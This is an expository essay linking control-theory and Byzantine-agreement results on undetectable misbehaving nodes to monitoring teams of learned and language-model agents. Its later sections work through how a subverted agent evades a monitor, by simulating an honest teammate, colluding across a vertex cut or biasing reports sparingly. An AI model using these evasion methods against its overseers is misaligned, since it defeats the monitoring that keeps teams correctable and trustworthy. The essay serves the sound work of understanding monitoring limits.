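# Do control-theoretic limits on detecting misbehaving nodes apply to teams of learned agents?

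## Networks of agents, subverted members and what it would mean for a result to carry over

Control theory is the mathematics of systems that change over time and how to steer them. One branch studies networks in which some members misbehave, such as a sensor that reports false readings, a vehicle that ignores its group's agreed speed, or a computer taken over by an intruder. If every node follows a simple linear rule, control theorists can prove when the other nodes can detect the misbehaving one and when they cannot, however much data they have. Engineers now also build teams of learned agents, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training. Some learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a reward, and others are large language models that read and write text. How much of the linear theory applies to such teams is an open question, and the answer depends on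 what "apply" means.

### A team, a subverted member and a monitor

*MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of language models as a directed graph. Each node is a model with its own role, instructions and tools, and each edge is a channel over which one agent sends messages to another. Common layouts include the chain, the ring, the hub with one agent at the centre, the hierarchy and the mesh. The operator knows the layout in advance because it is set in the configuration, but the layout only determines which messages are possible. Which messages shape the final answer depends on the task. The same kind of graph describes teams trained by reinforcement learning, except that their members may influence each other through actions in a shared environment, with or without messages.

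A *subverted agent* is a team member whose actions or messages come from an adversary, or from a goal other than the team's. According to *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026), a teammate can stop doing its part because it malfunctions, is silently compromised, or deliberately departs from the joint plan. The paper's example of silent compromise is prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read. In *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches*, Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram (2022) distinguish faults, which are unintentional and often random, from attacks, in which an intruder uses knowledge of the system to do more damage or leave fewer traces. Malfunctions are easier to detect, because a random fault looks like honest behaviour only by luck, whereas an attacker can try to imitate it.

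The *monitor* is the person or program that tries to catch the subverted agent, and it rarely sees everything. In control theory it is usually one of the nodes, which directly receives only its neighbours' values. In *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2023), it is a teammate that sees its own observations and another agent's actions, but not that other agent's observations. Li and colleagues consider an operator who could put a check on any channel but cannot check every message equally, since each check takes computation and time and sometimes blocks legitimate work. They also point out that cryptographic authentication can establish who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the sender is uncompromised or that the content is true.

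### Averaging nodes and learned policies

In the classical theorems, each node updates its value at every step to a weighted sum of its own value and its neighbours' values, using fixed weights. Networks of such nodes can synchronise clocks or settle on a common velocity for a group of robots. If x(t) lists all the values at step t and the table A contains all the weights, the whole network obeys x(t+1) = Ax(t). This is called a *linear time-invariant (LTI) network*. It is linear because it uses only weighted sums, and time-invariant because the weights never change. *Consensus Computation in Unreliable Networks* (Pasqualetti, Bicchi and Bullo, 2010) models a misbehaving agent as one that adds something of its own to the sum. The network then obeys x(t+1) = Ax(t) + u(t), where u(t) lists what each node adds and is zero for every honest node.

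Suppose a node has the value 6, its two neighbours have the values 2 and 4, and all three weights are one third. The node's next value should be 4. If it broadcasts 5 instead, a monitor that knows the rule subtracts the prediction from the observation and gets 1. This difference is the *residual*. The trusted description used to make the prediction, here the table A, is the *reference model*. With no noise in the network, a nonzero residual proves misbehaviour. A monitor that cannot see the neighbour with value 2 must infer its value from what the monitor receives over several steps. Control engineers call a program that does this a filter. It applies the known rule to the visible values and outputs residuals.

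A learned agent acts according to a *policy*, which plays the role that weights play in an averaging node. Kazari and colleagues define a policy as a map from an agent's whole history of private observations and past actions to its next action. The *honest policy* is the one an uncompromised agent follows, and it may involve chance. For language models, *INFA-Guard* (2026) represents an agent's reply as the model's output given the user's query and the neighbours' replies. Like the averaging rule, this takes in messages from the neighbours and produces one new message. But the new message comes from a trained network with a role description, a memory and external tools, which makes a monitor's task different in four ways.

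The first is nonlinearity. In a linear network, effects add up, so subtracting an honest run from a subverted one leaves another run of the same network, driven by the misbehaviour alone. Pasqualetti and colleagues use this to reduce the question of whether an honest run and a subverted run could give the monitor the same data to whether some motion of the system leaves the monitor's readings at zero. This reduction doesn't work for learned policies. The effect of one altered word in a message depends on the rest of the model's input, so nobody can study a deviation apart from the situation in which it occurs.

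Language models also introduce randomness, because they normally draw each word from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a way to isolate the effect in agents that use software tools. Every simulated tool returns the same output for the same input, so any difference in behaviour between runs has to come from the model. Setting the temperature to zero should in theory make a model deterministic, but *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that it did not. Over ten repetitions with identical settings, the share of tasks that an agent solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up, and for one model the variation was larger at temperature zero than at 0.6. These are success rates over whole sets of tasks, so they reveal little about single messages, but they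 are enough to rule out the exact test with the 4 and the 5. If an honest agent can produce many different outputs, a mismatch with the prediction does not by itself show misbehaviour, and the monitor has to estimate how probable the output would have been under the honest policy.

Learned agents also change over time. In a team that is still training, each agent's update changes the conditions in which the others act. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states formally that an agent's expected return may shift even when its own policy and the environment stay fixed, because its teammates have updated their policies. The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) stresses that these shifts come from a structured learning process, so a monitor cannot treat them as ordinary noise around a fixed rule.

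Language models can change their behaviour without any update to their weights. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) describes how the prompt, the transcript, retrieved memories and stored skills can all alter later actions after earlier outcomes. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested one of these channels by giving agents stored memories of personal preferences, such as thrift or impatience, that were irrelevant to the task. In all eight models the memories degraded the parameters of the agents' tool calls, at rates between 0.38 and 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral memories. The 105 scenarios were an iteratively refined stress test, so the rates don't indicate how often this happens in ordinary use. Nobody had subverted these agents, yet a monitor that compared them with their own earlier record could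 reasonably have flagged them. A frozen model with a growing memory is still a fixed rule if the memory counts as part of its state, but this is of little use to a monitor that cannot read the memory.

The last difference, and probably the most damaging, is the lack of a reference model. Kazari and colleagues observe that detection methods from control theory assume a known model of the environment and of the agents' control policies. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, the environment is unknown and neural networks approximate the policies, which they write makes model-based detection infeasible. They state this in their introduction without proving it, and it needs a qualification. An operator who trained the agents may well have the honest policy and can run a copy of it, but lacks the private observations on which the real agent acted and a model of the environment from which to infer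 them. Kazari and colleagues' own detector replaces the missing model with a trained predictor of each teammate's actions, which makes errors of its own.

One way to describe the loss is through the *honest class*, the set of all behaviours that the monitor must accept as possibly honest. This set contains a single model for an averaging network with known weights, but for a learned team it is large and its limits are not clearly defined.

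### Detection and identification on four nodes

Pirani and colleagues give a small example of how the shape of the graph limits a monitor. Node 1 needs a value that node 4 holds, and the true value is 2. The two have no direct link, so node 2 and node 3 each relay the value. Node 3 passes on the 2, but node 2 is subverted and passes on some other number. The conflicting reports are enough for *detection* (knowing that some agent is misbehaving) but not for *identification* (knowing which one), because the data would look the same if node 2 were honest and node 3 had made up the 2. A third relay would show which report was false, provided that only one of the three is subverted. The corresponding task for learned agents appears in *BARD-MARL* (2026), where the agents control traffic signals and the monitor has to name those that "should no longer be trusted".

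If both relays are subverted and agree on the same false number, node 1 receives consistent reports and cannot even detect the misbehavior. Nodes 2 and 3 form a *vertex cut*, a set of nodes whose removal splits the graph, here separating node 1 from node 4. The *connectivity* of a graph is the size of its smallest vertex cut, which here is two. By Menger's theorem, a graph has connectivity r exactly when r routes, sharing no node except their ends, join each pair of nodes. Connectivity therefore measures how many independent reports about a distant node a monitor can collect. The theorems for linear networks give exact limits, in terms of connectivity, on how many misbehaving nodes the others can detect or identify.

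No number of relays helps if node 4 itself is subverted, starts from a false value and then follows every rule. Pirani and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of all distributed algorithms for problems in which agents hold data that others need. Members of learned teams are often in that position, because each has private observations that its teammates cannot check.

### Three ways for a result to carry over

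Whether the linear theory carries over to learned teams is three separate questions. The first is whether some subverted agents would still be undetectable by any monitor. The second is whether enough connectivity would still guarantee that the monitor detects every subverted agent. The third is whether the algorithm, a filter that computes the answer from the monitor's data, would still work.

An impossibility proof needs only one attack that leaves the monitor with data that honest behaviour could explain or that points equally well to another node. Sundaram and Hadjicostis, in *Distributed Function Calculation via Linear Iterative Strategies*, recall an older result from computer science. If only 2f separate routes join two nodes, some set of f colluding nodes can keep one of the two from learning anything about the other, whatever the algorithm. The intuition is the same as in the four-node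 example and does not depend on weighted sums. Half the routes carry one value and half carry another, so the receiver has no reason to prefer either. A larger honest class also helps the attacker, because if the monitor's observations stay the same, every behaviour it must newly accept as honest is another possible disguise. This last step is an inference from the definitions, not a published theorem, but it gives some reason to expect that impossibility results will carry over well to learned agents.

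A guarantee covers every possible attack, and its proof may depend on any of the assumptions. Sundaram and Hadjicostis show that a node can recover all the values in the network despite f malicious nodes if it has at least 2f+1 separate routes from every node that is not a direct neighbour. Their proof assumes that honest nodes follow the linear rule and that the nodes know the table of weights. Without those assumptions the proof fails, though the conclusion might still hold for another reason. In the small example with a third relay, a majority vote among the three relays does not need linearity, but it does need honest relays to repeat the number exactly. If the relays are language models that summarise what they have read, two honest relays may disagree, so the vote no longer guarantees the right number.

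Algorithms are even more fragile, and they can fail where the guarantee holds. Even for linear networks, the complete identification procedure of Pasqualetti and colleagues requires every agent to know the whole table A. The number of filters each agent must design grows in proportion to the number of ways to pick k suspects from the other n−1 agents. There are 171 combinations with 20 agents and two suspects, and about 71.5 million with 100 agents and five suspects. Pasqualetti and colleagues concede that the computation may become too heavy as the network grows, and they offer a local method that needs less computation but catches only deviations above a threshold. A team of learned agents has no table A from which to build the filters. Conversely, a detector with no theorem behind it can work well against the attacks that people have tried. Kazari and colleagues' trained predictor is not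 guaranteed to catch every attack, so how well it works has to be tested by experiment.

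## Theorems for linear networks and the assumptions they use

### Undetectable and unidentifiable inputs

For averaging networks, there is an exact answer to what a monitor can detect. Pasqualetti and colleagues write the network and the monitor's data as

```
x(t+1) = A x(t) + B_K u_K(t)
y_j(t) = C_j x(t)
```

The first line is the earlier model of misbehaviour, except that only agents in a set K can now make additions. The vector u_K(t) contains these additions, and B_K assigns each one to the right agent. Node j is the monitor, and C_j picks out the values it receives from its neighbours. Each row of A sums to one. Under a mild condition on the graph, if no agent misbehaves, all the values converge to the same number, called the consensus. Any misbehaviour can be written as an addition, because an agent that ignores the rule and broadcasts some other number has in effect added the difference.

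An *undetectable input* is one for which there are two starting states p and q such that, at every step t,

```
y_j(p, u_K, t) = y_j(q, 0, t)
```

The left side is what node j receives when the network starts from p and the agents in K misbehave. The right side is what it receives in an honest run from q. If the two sides are equal at all times, node j cannot tell the runs apart, however much data or computing power it has. An *unidentifiable input* satisfies the same equation with a different group's input in place of the zero, so the monitor cannot tell which group is responsible. Every undetectable input is also unidentifiable, since "nobody misbehaved" is one of the competing explanations. Both definitions assume that the monitor does not know the starting state, which gives the attacker much of its freedom.

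Because effects add up in a linear network, subtracting the honest run from the subverted one leaves a run in which u_K drives the network from p − q and node j receives nothing but zeros. Such runs are the *zero dynamics* of the network. To find them, Pasqualetti and colleagues put A, B_K and C_j into one matrix that depends on a number z, which control theorists call a matrix pencil:

```
P(z) = [ zI − A   B_K ]
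       [ C_j       0  ]
```

A number z is an *invariant zero* if some nonzero state x₀ and some input direction g satisfy (zI − A)x₀ + B_K g = 0 and C_j x₀ = 0. The first equation means that the misbehaving agents can keep the network in a motion that starts at x₀ and is multiplied by z at every step. The second means that this motion doesn't show up in the monitor's data. The hidden motion dies out if |z| < 1, but if |z| > 1 it grows without limit while the monitor's data still look normal.

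### A subverted node in the middle of a line

The following example is a new calculation, not one from the papers, and it is small enough to check by hand. Three nodes stand in a line, 1–2–3, and each replaces its value by the plain average of its own value and its neighbours' values:

```
A = [ 1/2  1/2   0  ]
    [ 1/3  1/3  1/3 ]
    [  0   1/2  1/2 ]
```

Node 1 is the monitor and receives its own value and node 2's. Node 2 is subverted. The values start at (0, 0, 1). In an honest run, the consensus is the average of the starting values with weights 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, which is 2/7. In the subverted run, node 2 subtracts node 3's contribution from its update at every step, so u_2(t) = −x_3(t)/3.

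| Step | Honest run | Node 2 subverted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| 1 | (0, 1/3, 1/2) | (0, 0, 1/2) |
| 2 | (1/6, 5/18, 5/12) | (0, 0, 1/4) |
| Limit | (2/7, 2/7, 2/7) | (0, 0, 0) |

Node 1 receives 0 at every step, as it would if every node were honest and node 3 had started at 0. Node 3 keeps averaging its value with node 2's zero, so its value halves at each step and the consensus falls to 0. In terms of the pencil, x₀ = (0, 0, 1) and g = 1/3 satisfy both equations at z = 1/2, the only invariant zero.

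The attack requires little information, since node 2 uses only its own weight of 1/3 and the value that node 3 already sends it. Node 2 can also simulate a node 3 that started at any number b, not just 0, and average with the simulated node's values. Node 1's data then match an honest run from (0, 0, b), and the consensus becomes 2b/7.

### Connectivity and the number of misbehaving agents

The line has connectivity one, because removing node 2 splits it. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove more generally that, in any network with connectivity k, some group of k subverted nodes can escape detection by some other node. The k nodes can do this if they form a vertex cut with the monitor on one side, and each subtracts whatever reaches it from the far side. If the values on the monitor's side and in the cut start at zero, they then stay at zero, however the values beyond the cut change.

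Identification fails with about half as many malicious agents as detection does. Subtracting a run in which one group misbehaves from a run in which another does gives a run with both groups' inputs. The two groups are therefore indistinguishable if they have zero dynamics together, which they do whenever they jointly form a cut. So in a network with connectivity k, every agent can be sure of detecting at most k−1 malicious agents and of identifying at most ⌊(k−1)/2⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.

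| Connectivity k | Malicious agents every node can detect | Malicious agents every node can identify | Non-colluding faulty agents every node can identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

With k = 2 the limits are one and zero, as in the earlier example with two relays.

The last column is higher because faults do not coordinate. An unidentifiable input must satisfy an exact equation at every step, and Pasqualetti and colleagues argue that, except in pathological cases, only deliberately colluding agents will produce one. They therefore call a group *malicious* if its input is unidentifiable and *faulty* otherwise, so the label depends on the input rather than on intent. Connectivity of k+1 is enough to identify k faulty agents. Connectivity still limits identification because the nodes of a cut could have produced anything the monitor receives from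 behind them. It does not limit detection in the same way. However many agents are faulty, some of their inputs are detectable, because every agent's influence eventually reaches the monitor.

Pasqualetti and colleagues illustrate the row for k = 3 with eight nodes and random weights. Nodes 3 and 7 misbehave by adding random signals. Node 1 builds filters for each of the 35 groups of three possible misbehaving nodes among the other seven. When it tests the group 3, 4 and 7, only the residual for node 4 goes to zero, so node 1 can rule out node 4. But in the same network, nodes 2 and 4 can collude so that node 1 receives exactly the data that nodes 6 and 8 could have caused. They need to know the state of the whole network to do this, and Pasqualetti and colleagues leave open whether attackers with only local information could do the same.

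The cut argument gives upper limits. A separate theorem shows that a monitor can reach them, but it holds only *generically*. For a fixed graph, the nonzero weights for which the theorem fails all satisfy some polynomial equation, so they form a surface with no volume in the space of possible weights. If a network lies on this surface, an arbitrarily small random change to its weights moves it off with probability one. The theorem could still fail for a particular network, such as one whose weights were set equal for convenience. It also sets no lower limit on the size of the residual. Near the surface, misbehaviour may leave only a tiny trace, which is enough when the data contain no noise.

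### How much harm can stay hidden

In the earlier example, no number of relays could expose a false starting value. If an agent misreports its starting value by c, the consensus shifts by a constant, c times the agent's weight in the average. In the three-node line, node 2 has weight 3/7, so misreporting by 1 moves the consensus by 3/7. The other agents cannot detect the false value as long as it is one the agent might really have had.

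An attacker who keeps adding inputs does limited harm if all the invariant zeros are smaller than one in magnitude, because the inputs then have to fade and their total effect is a constant. In the line, node 2 adds −1/3, −1/6, −1/12 and so on, which sums to −2/3. Multiplying by node 2's weight of 3/7 gives a shift of −2/7, which exactly cancels the original consensus value of 2/7. If influence is spread evenly over n agents, each has weight 1/n, so a fading input of fixed size has less effect as the network grows. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that the zeros are always smaller than one in magnitude when the monitor receives values directly from every misbehaving agent.

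Otherwise there is no such limit. Pasqualetti and colleagues give an example network in which two malicious agents give the system invariant zeros at 0, 2 and −2, so a hidden disturbance can double at every step. They only remark that checking whether the network's state stays within an admissible range would detect such attacks. *Cyber-Physical Security of Vehicles* (2024), which applies the theory to the sideways motion of a car, calls attacks of this kind *disruptive*.

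Knowing something about the starting state helps the monitor a great deal. If node 1 in the line knew that node 3 started at 1, it would expect 1/3 from node 2 after one step, receive 0 and detect the misbehavior. Knowing only a range also helps. Suppose all the nodes know that every starting value lies between 0 and 1. Node 2 can misreport its own starting value as some a in that range and imitate a node 3 that started at some b in that range. The consensus is then (3a + 2b)/7, so node 2 can only move it within the range 0 to 5/7 without alerting node 1. Node 3 is harder to fool, because it knows its own value. In the run where node 2 always sends 0, node 3 can tell that node 2 would be honest only if node 1 had started at −1, which is out of range.

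Chen, Kar and Moura (2015), in *Dynamic Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems with Side Initial State Information*, prove the general version for linear systems. Their detector knows some linear function of the starting state, which the attacker cannot alter. An attack is undetectable exactly when it has the same effect on the data as a change in the starting state that some input could hide completely and that leaves the known function's value the same. Knowing more about the starting state can therefore make more attacks detectable. In their simulation, an attacker controlled both actuators and two of the three sensors of a remotely piloted aircraft. A detector without prior knowledge raised no alarm during the 31 steps of the attack, but one that knew the initial horizontal velocity raised an alarm at step 3.

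Even knowing the complete starting state is not always enough to detect an attack, because some systems allow attacks that have no effect on the data, whatever the starting state. In a consensus network, such an attack takes at least two agents. Pasqualetti and colleagues show that if the starting state is known, a single intruder cannot deviate without changing what every observer receives. So if a flock has already settled on a common velocity, any one member's deviation can be detected. Two agents can sometimes cancel each other's effects; in another of the paper's examples, what agent 6 receives does not change as long as agents 1 and 2 add exactly opposite amounts.

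A learned agent's closest equivalent of a starting state is its initial prompt, memory and private observations. An operator who records these before the run has roughly what Chen and colleagues call side information, but needs a model of the agent to work out how it should behave given them.

### Monitors that check once, keep watching or send test signals

These results do not depend on averaging. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, consider any linear system in which attackers may alter both the state and the measurements, including power grids, water networks and other physical systems under computer control. The attackers collude, know the whole model and can observe the full state. The main theorem is that a monitor that knows the model and watches over time cannot detect an attack if and only if the attack excites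 only the zero dynamics. They also show that some group of k attackers is unidentifiable exactly when some group of at most 2k attackers is undetectable, which is the general form of the factor of two in the table.

They compare this *dynamic* monitor with two others. A *static* monitor checks whether the measurements taken at one moment are consistent with one another and ignores how the system moves between moments. It cannot detect any attack on the state itself, because an altered state still gives consistent measurements. It also misses false measurements that fit some possible state. Earlier work had shown that corrupting four measurements can be enough to get past a static check in a standard test grid with 14 connection points. The dynamic monitor detects any number of corrupted measurements, provided that one reading, the rotor angle of a generator, is trustworthy. It can reconstruct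 the state of the entire grid from this reading and the model, and then compare every other measurement with that state.

The power grid is probably the best illustration of how useful a reference model is. A monitor can infer the state of the rest of the grid from a trusted reading only because the model's equations connect the two. In *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks*, Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2011) assume that the model's parameters are known. They mention that grid operators relied on static checks for many years partly because an accurate dynamic model was hard to obtain, but point out that engineers can now measure or estimate the parameters.

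An *active* monitor adds test signals that the attacker does not know. This works against a replay attack, in which an intruder records normal sensor readings and plays them back later, because the recording contains no response to the new signals. But in the worst case, active monitors are no stronger than dynamic ones. In a linear network, the data are the response to the attack plus the response to the test signals. The response to the test signals is the same with or without an attack, so it drops out of the comparison. An attack that was undetectable without the test signals therefore remains undetectable with them, even if the attacker never learns what they were.

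Assuming an omniscient attacker strengthens the guarantees but weakens the impossibility results, because a real intruder may lack the necessary knowledge. Some attacks require very little knowledge, though. In a simulated city water network with seven pressure sensors, Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo design an attack that steals water from a reservoir, falsifies the reservoir's sensor and adjusts a pump to make up for the lost pressure. The attacker must know the pressure at that reservoir and the part of the model that links it to the pump, but not the rest of the network's structure or its initial state.

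### Which assumptions each proof uses

The table sorts the published proofs by assumption. None of these papers does this, so the entries are an interpretation.

| Result | Linearity | Known A | Noiseless data | Synchronous updates | Identical broadcasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k agents on a cut can escape detection | Only to cancel by subtraction | Attackers need only their own weights | No | To time the cancellation | No |
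| Two halves of a cut are indistinguishable | Yes | Attackers need the weights and the state | No | Yes | No |
| Test signals do not help in the worst case | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Enough connectivity makes detection and identification possible | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Filters find the culprits | Yes | Yes, and a limit on their number | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The result in the first row needs the fewest assumptions. The subverted nodes have to know what arrives from beyond the cut and be able to send what they would have sent if something else had arrived. In a linear network, a node does this by subtraction, but an older argument from computer science doesn't need subtraction. The theorem about faults behind a cut doesn't need sums either, because its proof only uses the fact that a cut node can broadcast any value. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo show that if a noiseless linear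 system has undetectable attacks, the same system with noise has them too, and that noise gives attackers more ways to avoid detection.

The proof that two halves of a cut are indistinguishable depends more heavily on linearity, because it subtracts one attacked run from another. The conclusion needs a different proof for nonlinear nodes.

The guarantees need the assumptions in every column. Even "generic" is defined by a table of weights, since the exceptional cases are solutions of a polynomial equation in those weights. A trained network has no such table of weights from one agent to another, and no theorem shows that its behaviour avoids the exceptional cases.

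When the monitor does not know A, the honest class is a family of rules instead of a single rule, and the attacker can pick the most harmful one. In the three-node line, suppose node 1 knows that the values start at (0, 0, 1), which was enough to expose the earlier attack, but does not know how much weight node 2 gives to node 3. Node 2 now uses 0.01 instead of 1/3 and divides the rest equally between itself and node 1. The consensus falls from about 0.29 to about 0.01. Node 1 has no grounds for an alarm, because an honest node with these weights would have behaved exactly the same way.

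The filters depend on noiseless data because the monitor clears a node when its residual becomes exactly zero. If honest behaviour has any randomness, every residual is nonzero and the monitor has to set a threshold. The filters also depend on synchrony because they advance once per communication round. If a message arrives a round late, the filter compares it with the wrong prediction and an honest node looks subverted.

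Researchers have relaxed the assumption that the graph is fixed. For robots with intermittent contact, *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks for Resilient Cooperation of Multi-Robot Systems* (2024) requires the graph to be connected only over a window of time, not at every instant, and still concludes that almost no attacks can stay hidden. In *Robust Optimal Network Topology Switching for Zero Dynamics Attacks*, Tsukamoto, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) choose how the graph changes to expose hidden attacks. Both papers still assume a linear system.

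Pasqualetti and colleagues assume that every agent, misbehaving or not, sends the same value to all its neighbours. This easily overlooked assumption matters a great deal. It lets a well-behaved node in a fully connected network of n nodes identify as many as n−1 misbehaving ones, because the node receives everyone's true starting value in the first round. When agents may send anything to anyone, an older theorem shows that agreement is possible only if fewer than a third are malicious. Pirani and colleagues point out that an attacker can tell different neighbours different things when messages travel point to point, which is how language-model agents usually communicate.

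In the line, node 3 caught the attack that fooled node 1 because both received the same number from node 2. With separate channels, node 2 can send node 1 the values from an honest run that starts at (0, 0, 0) and send node 3 the values from an honest run that starts at (1, 0, 1). Node 1 settles on 0 and node 3 on 4/7. Each node's data could have come from an honest team with starting values between 0 and 1, so neither raises an alarm. Separate channels also make the bounds harder to apply, because the linear model counts a false value on a single link as misbehaviour by the node that receives it. One agent that sends different false values to three neighbours then counts as three misbehaving agents, which is one more than the theorem guarantees can be identified in a network with connectivity five, and the filters would flag the neighbours instead of the sender.

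The result on test signals is an exception to the general pattern because it is an impossibility result whose proof requires linearity. If the responses to separate inputs do not simply add, the test signal's effect no longer cancels out of the comparison, and a well-chosen test may change how a deviation shows in the data. A subverted language model that behaves normally on routine messages may respond differently from an honest one to an unexpected question. Testing does not guarantee detection, since an attacker who knows how an honest agent would answer can still give that answer. But the theorem of Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo gives no reason to think that testing is useless for learned agents.

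## Impossibility proofs that need no linearity

### The three-node line with an arbitrary update rule

In the averaging version of the three-node line, node 2 moved the consensus from 2/7 to 0 by subtracting node 3's contribution. Learned agents' messages are not sums, so node 2 cannot subtract a contribution from them. But it can get the same result by running a copy of an honest team and sending node 1 whatever the copy would have sent. The argument below adapts an old idea from computer science, but this version is a new derivation, not a published theorem.

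Keep the line 1–2–3 with node 1 as the monitor, and let every node follow any honest policy at all. Node 2 first invents a starting point for node 3, meaning a prompt, a memory and private observations that node 3 might have had. It then runs a copy of node 3 from that starting point, along with a copy of its own honest policy, and does three things in every round:

1. It gives the copy of itself the latest messages from the real node 1 and the imagined node 3.
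2. It sends node 1 whatever the copy of itself writes to node 1.
3. It passes the copy's message for node 3 to the imagined node 3, and throws away what the real node 3 sends.

Node 1's record would be the same in an honest run where node 3 really had the invented starting point. The proof is by induction. Node 1 begins both runs in the same state. If its record is the same up to some round, it sends the same next message, so the copies receive what honest nodes would have received, and node 2's next message is the same too. A detector can only use the record, so if it raises an alarm in the dishonest run, it also raises a false alarm in the honest one. The argument doesn't require sums or fixed weights, and it also covers agents that learn or rewrite their memories, as long as the copies do so in the same way.

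For example, suppose each node replaces its value with the largest of its own and its neighbours' values. From the start (0, 0, 1), an honest team reaches (1, 1, 1) in two steps. If node 2 instead acts as if node 3 had started at 0, it sends 0 forever, and node 1 receives the same values as in an honest run from (0, 0, 0). Node 3 is harder to fool than in the averaging network. If it receives the same broadcasts as node 1, it can detect the misbehaviour after one round, because an honest node 2 would have moved to 1 whatever value node 1 held. So a nonlinear rule can help some members of the team, but it doesn't help node 1. If node 2 has a separate channel to each neighbour, it can also fool node 3 by behaving honestly on node 3's channel.

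### Random policies and plausible worlds

If the honest policies involve chance, the copies draw their own random numbers. Node 1's record then no longer matches one particular honest run, but it has the same probability distribution as in an honest run with the invented start s. For any test that node 1 might apply,

```
P(alarm | attack that imagines s) = P(alarm | honest run in which s is true)
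```

The total variation distance between the two distributions is zero, so more data doesn't help distinguish them. The equation assumes that nodes 1 and 3 share no secret random numbers.

A monitor could still raise an alarm whenever s looks very unlikely, and accept false alarms in the rare cases where s is true. This limits what the attacker can do over many tasks. Suppose node 3 reads contracts, one in ten of which contains a penalty clause, and node 2 reports the findings to node 1. If node 2 hides the clause in a single contract, node 1 sees a report of no clause, which is correct for nine contracts out of ten. If node 2 hides every clause in 100 contracts, node 1 sees 100 such reports in a row, which an honest team would produce about once in 38,000 times. Node 2 could avoid this by ignoring the contracts and reporting a clause in a random tenth of them, so that the reports have the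 right statistics but are unrelated to the contracts. A node in this position can therefore always destroy information without being detected, but it can push decisions in one direction only sparingly.

Several subverted agents that together form a vertex cut can use the same method, but they must share one simulation, or their accounts of the far side will contradict each other. They can agree in advance on the invented starting state and the random numbers, but the simulated agents also react to what the monitor's side sends to each colluder, so the colluders need a way to tell each other what they have received. They don't need this in the averaging network, where each colluder subtracts whatever reaches it from beyond the cut, or in a one-way pipeline, where nothing flows from the monitor back to the agents it is monitoring.

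### Two relays that accuse each other

The same method shows why a cut of 2k nodes prevents a monitor from identifying k culprits. Take the earlier example in which nodes 2 and 3 relay node 4's number to node 1, but suppose that all four are language models, so that node 1 can question the relays and node 4 can comment on them. Consider two possible situations:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
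| Number that node 4 holds | 2 | 5 |
| Subverted relay | Node 3 | Node 2 |
| What the subverted relay does | Sends node 4 nothing, and simulates a node 4 that holds 5 and hears nothing from node 2 | Sends node 4 nothing, and simulates a node 4 that holds 2 and hears nothing from node 3 |
| Node 2's report to node 1 | The number is 2, and node 4 complains that node 3 is silent | The same |
| Node 3's report to node 1 | The number is 5, and node 4 complains that node 2 is silent | The same |

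Node 1 can detect that something is wrong, but each relay accuses the other in exactly the same way in both cases. Further questions don't help, because the honest relay passes messages to and from the real node 4, while the faulty relay acts as an honest one would with a simulated node 4. If node 1 names node 3 with probability p in case A, it also names node 3 with probability p in case B, where node 3 is innocent. Therefore, no method can be right more than half the time in both cases.

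Replacing each relay with a group of k nodes gives the limit for a cut of 2k nodes. If the cut has 2k + 1 nodes, the extra node can be honest in both cases and pass on the real number, so the two records differ.

Dolev (1981), in *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment*, used almost the same network to study *Byzantine agreement*. One processor sends a value to all the others. The reliable processors must all settle on the same value, and if the sender is reliable, it must be the value that was sent. In Dolev's example, processors u and w separate x from y, and the faulty one acts as a "filter" that makes x and y receive different values. Knowing that the faulty processor is either u or w doesn't help. For larger cuts, Dolev splits the cut into two groups and treats each as a single processor. *The Byzantine generals strike again* (Dolev, 1982) shows that agreement is possible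 if and only if the number of faulty processors is less than half the connectivity and less than a third of all processors.

Dolev's theorem doesn't depend on linearity, because its processors can run any program. Its connectivity condition is the same as the limit of ⌊(k−1)/2⌋ for identification in linear networks, and Pasqualetti and colleagues describe the result as a fundamental limitation whatever protocol the agents use. Dolev's 1981 paper proves the same limits whether or not the processors know the network's layout.

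Dolev points out, though, that faulty processors can often stay anonymous even when the reliable ones reach agreement, so a team may be able to get the right answer without finding the culprit. He also explains why every guarantee needs an assumed maximum number of faulty members. If a processor receives a message from another processor, z, that differs from everyone else's, it can't conclude that z is faulty, because the two may be the only reliable processors in the system. Such a maximum is hard to justify for language-model teams. If all the agents run on the same model, an injected instruction that works on one may well work on the others.

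### Why a third of the team can be too many

Dolev's other condition, that fewer than a third of the members are faulty, applies even when everyone has a direct link to everyone else. It goes back to *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in which a commander sends orders to two lieutenants. Lieutenant 1 is ordered to attack, but Lieutenant 2 says he was told to retreat. Lieutenant 1 can't tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave them different orders. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, Lieutenant 1 must attack, because a loyal lieutenant has to obey a loyal commander. Since he can't tell the two cases apart, he must also attack when the commander is the traitor. In that case Lieutenant 2, by the same reasoning, retreats, so one traitor has made two loyal generals act differently.

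Lamport and his co-authors warn their readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. Fischer, Lynch and Merritt (1986), in *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems*, replaced such stories with a short and rigorous construction. Suppose that three programs A, B and C could always reach agreement despite one traitor. Each starts with 0 or 1, and if all the honest ones start with the same number, they must settle on it. Take two copies of each program and connect them in a ring, giving the first copies the number 0 and the second copies the number 1:

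```
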